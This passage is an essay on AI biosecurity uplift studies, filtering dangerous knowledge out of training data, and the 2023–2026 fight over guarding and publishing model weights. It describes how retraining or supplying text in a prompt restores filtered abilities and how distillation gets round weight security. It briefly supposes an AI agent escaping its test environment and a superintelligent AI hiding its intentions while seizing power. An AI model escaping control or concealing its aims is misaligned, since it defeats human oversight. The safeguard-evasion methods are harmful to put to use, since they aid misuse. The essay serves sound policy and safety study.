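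Later studies added a comparison between people using a language model and people with only the internet. In early 2024 RAND, a research institute, found no statistically significant difference between the attack plans of teams in the two groups. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 on 100 people that January found a slight improvement that could have been chance. But by May 2025, a small trial by Anthropic had found that people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high on a planning task as those with only the internet. That spring researchers also published a test of practical virology problems, the kind a student would normally take to a more experienced colleague. OpenAI's o3 model got 44 percent right, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. Evidently, at least some of the knowledge people called tacit can be put into words.

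In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone while they learned a series of laboratory tasks. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core series, compared with 7 percent of the other group, so the models made no clear difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could also have been chance. Another study, published in the same month of 2026 as this one, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based biology problems as those without it. MacKenzie and Spinardi would probably have expected AI to help more with such problems than with laboratory work. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the results may understate what current models can do.

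### Leaving the knowledge out

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can't take back the copies, and the Llama experiment showed that they can't rely on the model's refusals either. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make models that lacked dangerous knowledge. They trained several from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first flagged any training text that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the main collection. For one model they removed all the flagged texts. For another they used a small AI classifier in the last phase of training to pick out the harmless flagged texts and put them back. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

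O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with harmless questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Earlier safeguards, added after a model had finished learning, had usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining, but the filtered models withstood 10,000. This makes sense if the earlier methods mostly suppressed knowledge without removing it. A little training can restore a suppressed ability, but a model that never had the ability must learn it from the beginning.

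An attacker could run many more than 10,000 steps, since the whole attack took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good texts. The collection they used was fairly harmless, yet it and its test questions had cost its makers more than $200,000. Dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

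The protection failed when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. The filtered models could then answer correctly, as the unfiltered model could. An extra safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of dangerous topics prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who already has the text could read it themselves. That is only partly reassuring, because a model might explain a passage that its reader couldn't follow. The experiment used small models, weaker than others of their size, and tested them only on multiple-choice questions.

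*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 study by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, suggests that filtering training data may work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An unfiltered model could have learned as much medicine as their largest filtered model with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. The filtered model had under 2 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

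Filtering training data is less useful when the removed material is easy to find. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants. Another group later retrained it on genomes of human viruses and restored some of the missing ability. If one group posts retrained weights, everyone else can download them without collecting any data, just as most people who copied films never had to break the copy protection themselves.

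## The dispute over containing AI model weights, 2023–2026

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers, approving applicants case by case and sending each a download link. Within days someone had posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which has downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology company's private model had leaked to the public.

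Whoever made the torrent had accidentally left Meta's download link in it. A researcher who posts online as shawwn noticed the link while waiting for the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. He found that the link fetched the files straight from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. The largest model had 65 billion weights of two bytes each, so downloading it at that speed would take about ten minutes. He told his followers, and Meta shut the link off within two hours. It took him 90 minutes to put a full copy on a hosting service that charges nothing for downloads. Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub, where programmers share code, and at least one page went offline. The notices did not affect the torrent, which had no central server to shut down.

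In a June 2023 letter to Meta, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called the leak predictable and asked whether the company had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's servers instead of sending them the weights (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A month later Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2.

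### The case that guarding weights is pointless

Alec Muffett, a British security engineer, saw the leak as the start of a familiar pattern. His early 2025 article *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, which doesn't use Brand's words, compares AI models with encryption, copied music and films, and above all Unix, an operating system that belonged to the telephone company AT&T. AT&T let universities have the Unix source code for research under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. Programmers shared copies and hoarded printouts for about 20 years. Then Linux, a free system that did much the same job, became good enough to replace Unix, and most commercial versions died out. Muffett concluded that a company stays ahead by giving its work away and improving it faster than its rivals.

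His precedents all involve material that had been shared with outsiders. AT&T gave the source code to universities, record companies sold their songs to the public, and cryptographers had published their methods. The darknet paper assumes that some buyers will be able to copy anything a seller distributes widely. That assumption applies to LLaMA, because Meta sent out links to it, but not to closed weights, which are no more widely distributed than Google's ranking program.

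Linux supports Muffett's argument better than the smuggled printouts do. Volunteers wrote it without AT&T's code, so AT&T could have guarded every copy of Unix and still lost its market. But that is an argument about competition, and it gives a company little reason to publish a model it thinks is dangerous.

Catalini, an economist who helped create Facebook's abandoned digital currency Libra, borrows from Brand when he says intelligence will want to be free "as in speech, not as in beer", which turns a remark about price into the moral claim. He also makes the containment claim. He argues that the ideas are already circulating, that open models are close behind, and that governments will fail to restrict weights just as, in his view, they failed to stop people holding their own digital money. Yet he expects openness to win only in the end, possibly after "a long, dark period of an intelligence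 caste system" in which a few companies and officials decide who may use the best models. Those companies could charge a great deal in the meantime, which fits the other half of Brand's paradox, that information also wants to be expensive. Catalini therefore accepts that containment might work for a long time, and he objects to the power it would give those in charge.

### What guarding weights would take

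Muffett was responding to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of what it would take to prevent their theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists and listed 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. They defined five levels of security by the kinds of attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
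|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, a second check besides the password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
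| 5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

In 2024, RAND judged that level 5 could not yet be reached and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The specialists disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would keep anyone out, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a major state that made the theft a priority.

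Laboratories publish little about their defences, so it is hard to tell how much these have improved since. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its Claude Opus 4 model, meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. The measures were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, which puts Anthropic's goal at roughly RAND's third security level.

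Muffett is probably right, then, that a determined state could take a laboratory's weights. That would not put them on 4chan. A spy agency would keep quiet about the theft, and the specialists told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public. The leaks RAND could point to were LLaMA and, arguably, a model from the French company Mistral that got out in January 2024 through a customer's employee. In both cases the developer had given outsiders a copy. (An AI agent that gets out of its test environment and onto the internet is a different event from a leak, because its weights normally stay on the developer's servers.)

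### Copying a model and running it

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model. The model's download page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in a 4-bit format. These weights take up 1.4 terabytes and would take a little over three hours to download at 1 gigabit per second. They are almost 90 billion times as large as the 16-byte disc key that Digg's users spread in 2007.

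Limiting how fast data can leave a building makes a model this large slow to steal. If hardware let out only 1 megabyte a second, a thief would need 16 days to send K3 through it, but the same connection could carry about 170,000 words of answers every second. RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and inconvenience honest users little, while others thought they would not work and would hinder everyone. Anthropic included an early version of these limits in its 2025 measures.

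Running the model is harder than copying it, because the weights have to sit in fast memory. A high-end Nvidia data-centre chip holds 141 gigabytes, so K3's 1.56-terabyte download would need twelve. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The site also calculated that 25 of the best-equipped Mac minis from 2024 could just hold the weights, but the connections between them would be far too slow. K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each piece of text it produces, which saves a lot of computing but no memory, because the next piece may need different ones.

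The largest LLaMA, by contrast, ran on a single chip that shawwn could rent for about $2 an hour. Muffett wrote of people running a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 PCs, though 爱范儿 points out that most people who ran that model at home had much smaller versions of it. Hardware is now a real obstacle for an individual, but a minor one for a government or a large company. A criminal group could rent what it needs if no cloud company asked questions.

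### Other ways to get the same abilities

People who want a model's abilities often don't need to steal anything. Weights most often spread when developers publish them, as Meta did with Llama 2 and Moonshot did with K3. A company does this when it decides it will gain more from having its model widely used than from withholding it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In March 2023, Stanford researchers paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then trained the smallest LLaMA model on them, without access to OpenAI's weights. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's did, but it made things up, and the researchers soon took down their public demonstration. RAND counts distillation as a form of attack, but the security measures of level 5 don't prevent it, since anyone who can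 buy answers can train on them. A company can only watch for customers who ask suspiciously many questions and close their accounts.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. How much distillation contributed to any particular model is hard to establish, because the companies that complain about it sell competing models and the ones they accuse have little reason to publish their training data.

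A rival can also develop the same abilities independently, as the Soviet Union did with the hydrogen bomb and Linux's programmers did with Unix. RAND notes that an engineer can carry a model's general design out in his head. But a rival also needs chips and data to build the model. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, and this expense is why some people would rather control chips than ideas. Amodei argues that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. K3 complicates his argument because it came close to the best American models despite years of export controls. But it did not overtake them, and Amodei attributes part of its progress to smuggling and distillation.

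### The policy fight of 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and calls the step unprecedented. The Biden administration had written a rule in January 2025 on exporting the most powerful closed weights, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. The new order went further because it covered using a model as well as holding a copy.

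Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had not published the order. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

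This order took effect at once because the models ran on servers that one company controlled. The encryption controls of the 1990s could not stop foreigners from writing their own programs, and a letter to Meta could not have had the same effect on LLaMA. But the order also made closed models look unreliable. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, reported that customers, especially in Europe, now doubted whether they should depend on American models for anything essential, and that more American businesses were talking about open models, the best of which were Chinese.

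K3 came out a few weeks later, and the Trump administration was soon reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). Technology companies responded on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed late.

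The signatories argue that open models lower prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many more people look for flaws. They add that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure, since thieves can break into them too. They accept that developers lose control of weights by publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they do not argue that weights are bound to get out. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and ask for narrow laws against its abuse, which Willison found the one surprising part of the letter.

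Anthropic did not sign the letter. Amodei replied on July 27 that the company had never asked for a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop terrorists or foreign armies from using them. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, his main example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute even if everything went well.

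Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. The other side has commercial interests too. Forlini points out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies which build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap. A more substantial objection is that if developers may not publish a model that fails a test, the test amounts to a ban on that model, and the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and would therefore need China's agreement.

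Federal policy was still unsettled in December. An executive order from June asks companies to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the order works as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about how the scheme works, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so it was hard for outsiders to tell how it would affect open weights. Later that month Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* Mandatory testing of the kind Amodei wants therefore looks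 unlikely soon.

### What a few months are worth

Even if nobody leaks or steals a closed model, an open one usually matches it before long. Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI have both estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the gap at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though it beats one or both on some tests.

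Some of those wins make the gap look smaller than it is. K3 scored 42 on a test of long programming tasks and Fable 5 scored 35, but on 35 percent of the tasks Fable 5's safeguards passed the work to a weaker model. Someone who wanted to misuse K3 would either face no such safeguard or be able to remove it.

A company with a lead of four to six months can charge more than its rivals during that time, and it can gain another lead by releasing a better model, so a lead can pay for itself without being permanent. This roughly matches Brand's claim about price, since each new product starts out expensive and then gets cheaper.

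The same months give defenders time to make repairs. In April, Anthropic gave selected organizations an early version of Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model as good. Finding the flaws proved faster than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a critical review that counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Seven months had passed by then, longer than either estimate of the gap. The gap is probably still useful, since defenders can start with the worst flaws, but it is too short for them to fix everything.

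If Amodei is right about biology, six months would be even less useful there. Governments could use the time to make DNA suppliers check their orders, which would help guard against misuse of any model. How much models help with laboratory work also matters, and the 2025 trial with novices left that uncertain.

Alexander accepts that open weights are dangerous and probably won't last, but he is neutral about banning them now. He thinks governments seldom prepare for disasters but reliably overreact to small ones. He argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects a costly hack or a clumsy anthrax mailing to come first and prompt a ban. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI trying to seize power, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. He also admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so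 fast, that a large attack might come before any small one.

A ban imposed after the first attack would stop developers from publishing new models, but it would not recall the one the attacker had used or any others that people had already downloaded. Alexander's plan therefore depends on those models being only slightly dangerous. If open models were six months behind closed ones, the closed models would give some warning that this was about to change, but only if someone tested them for it, and governments would have to act on the results before the open versions arrived.
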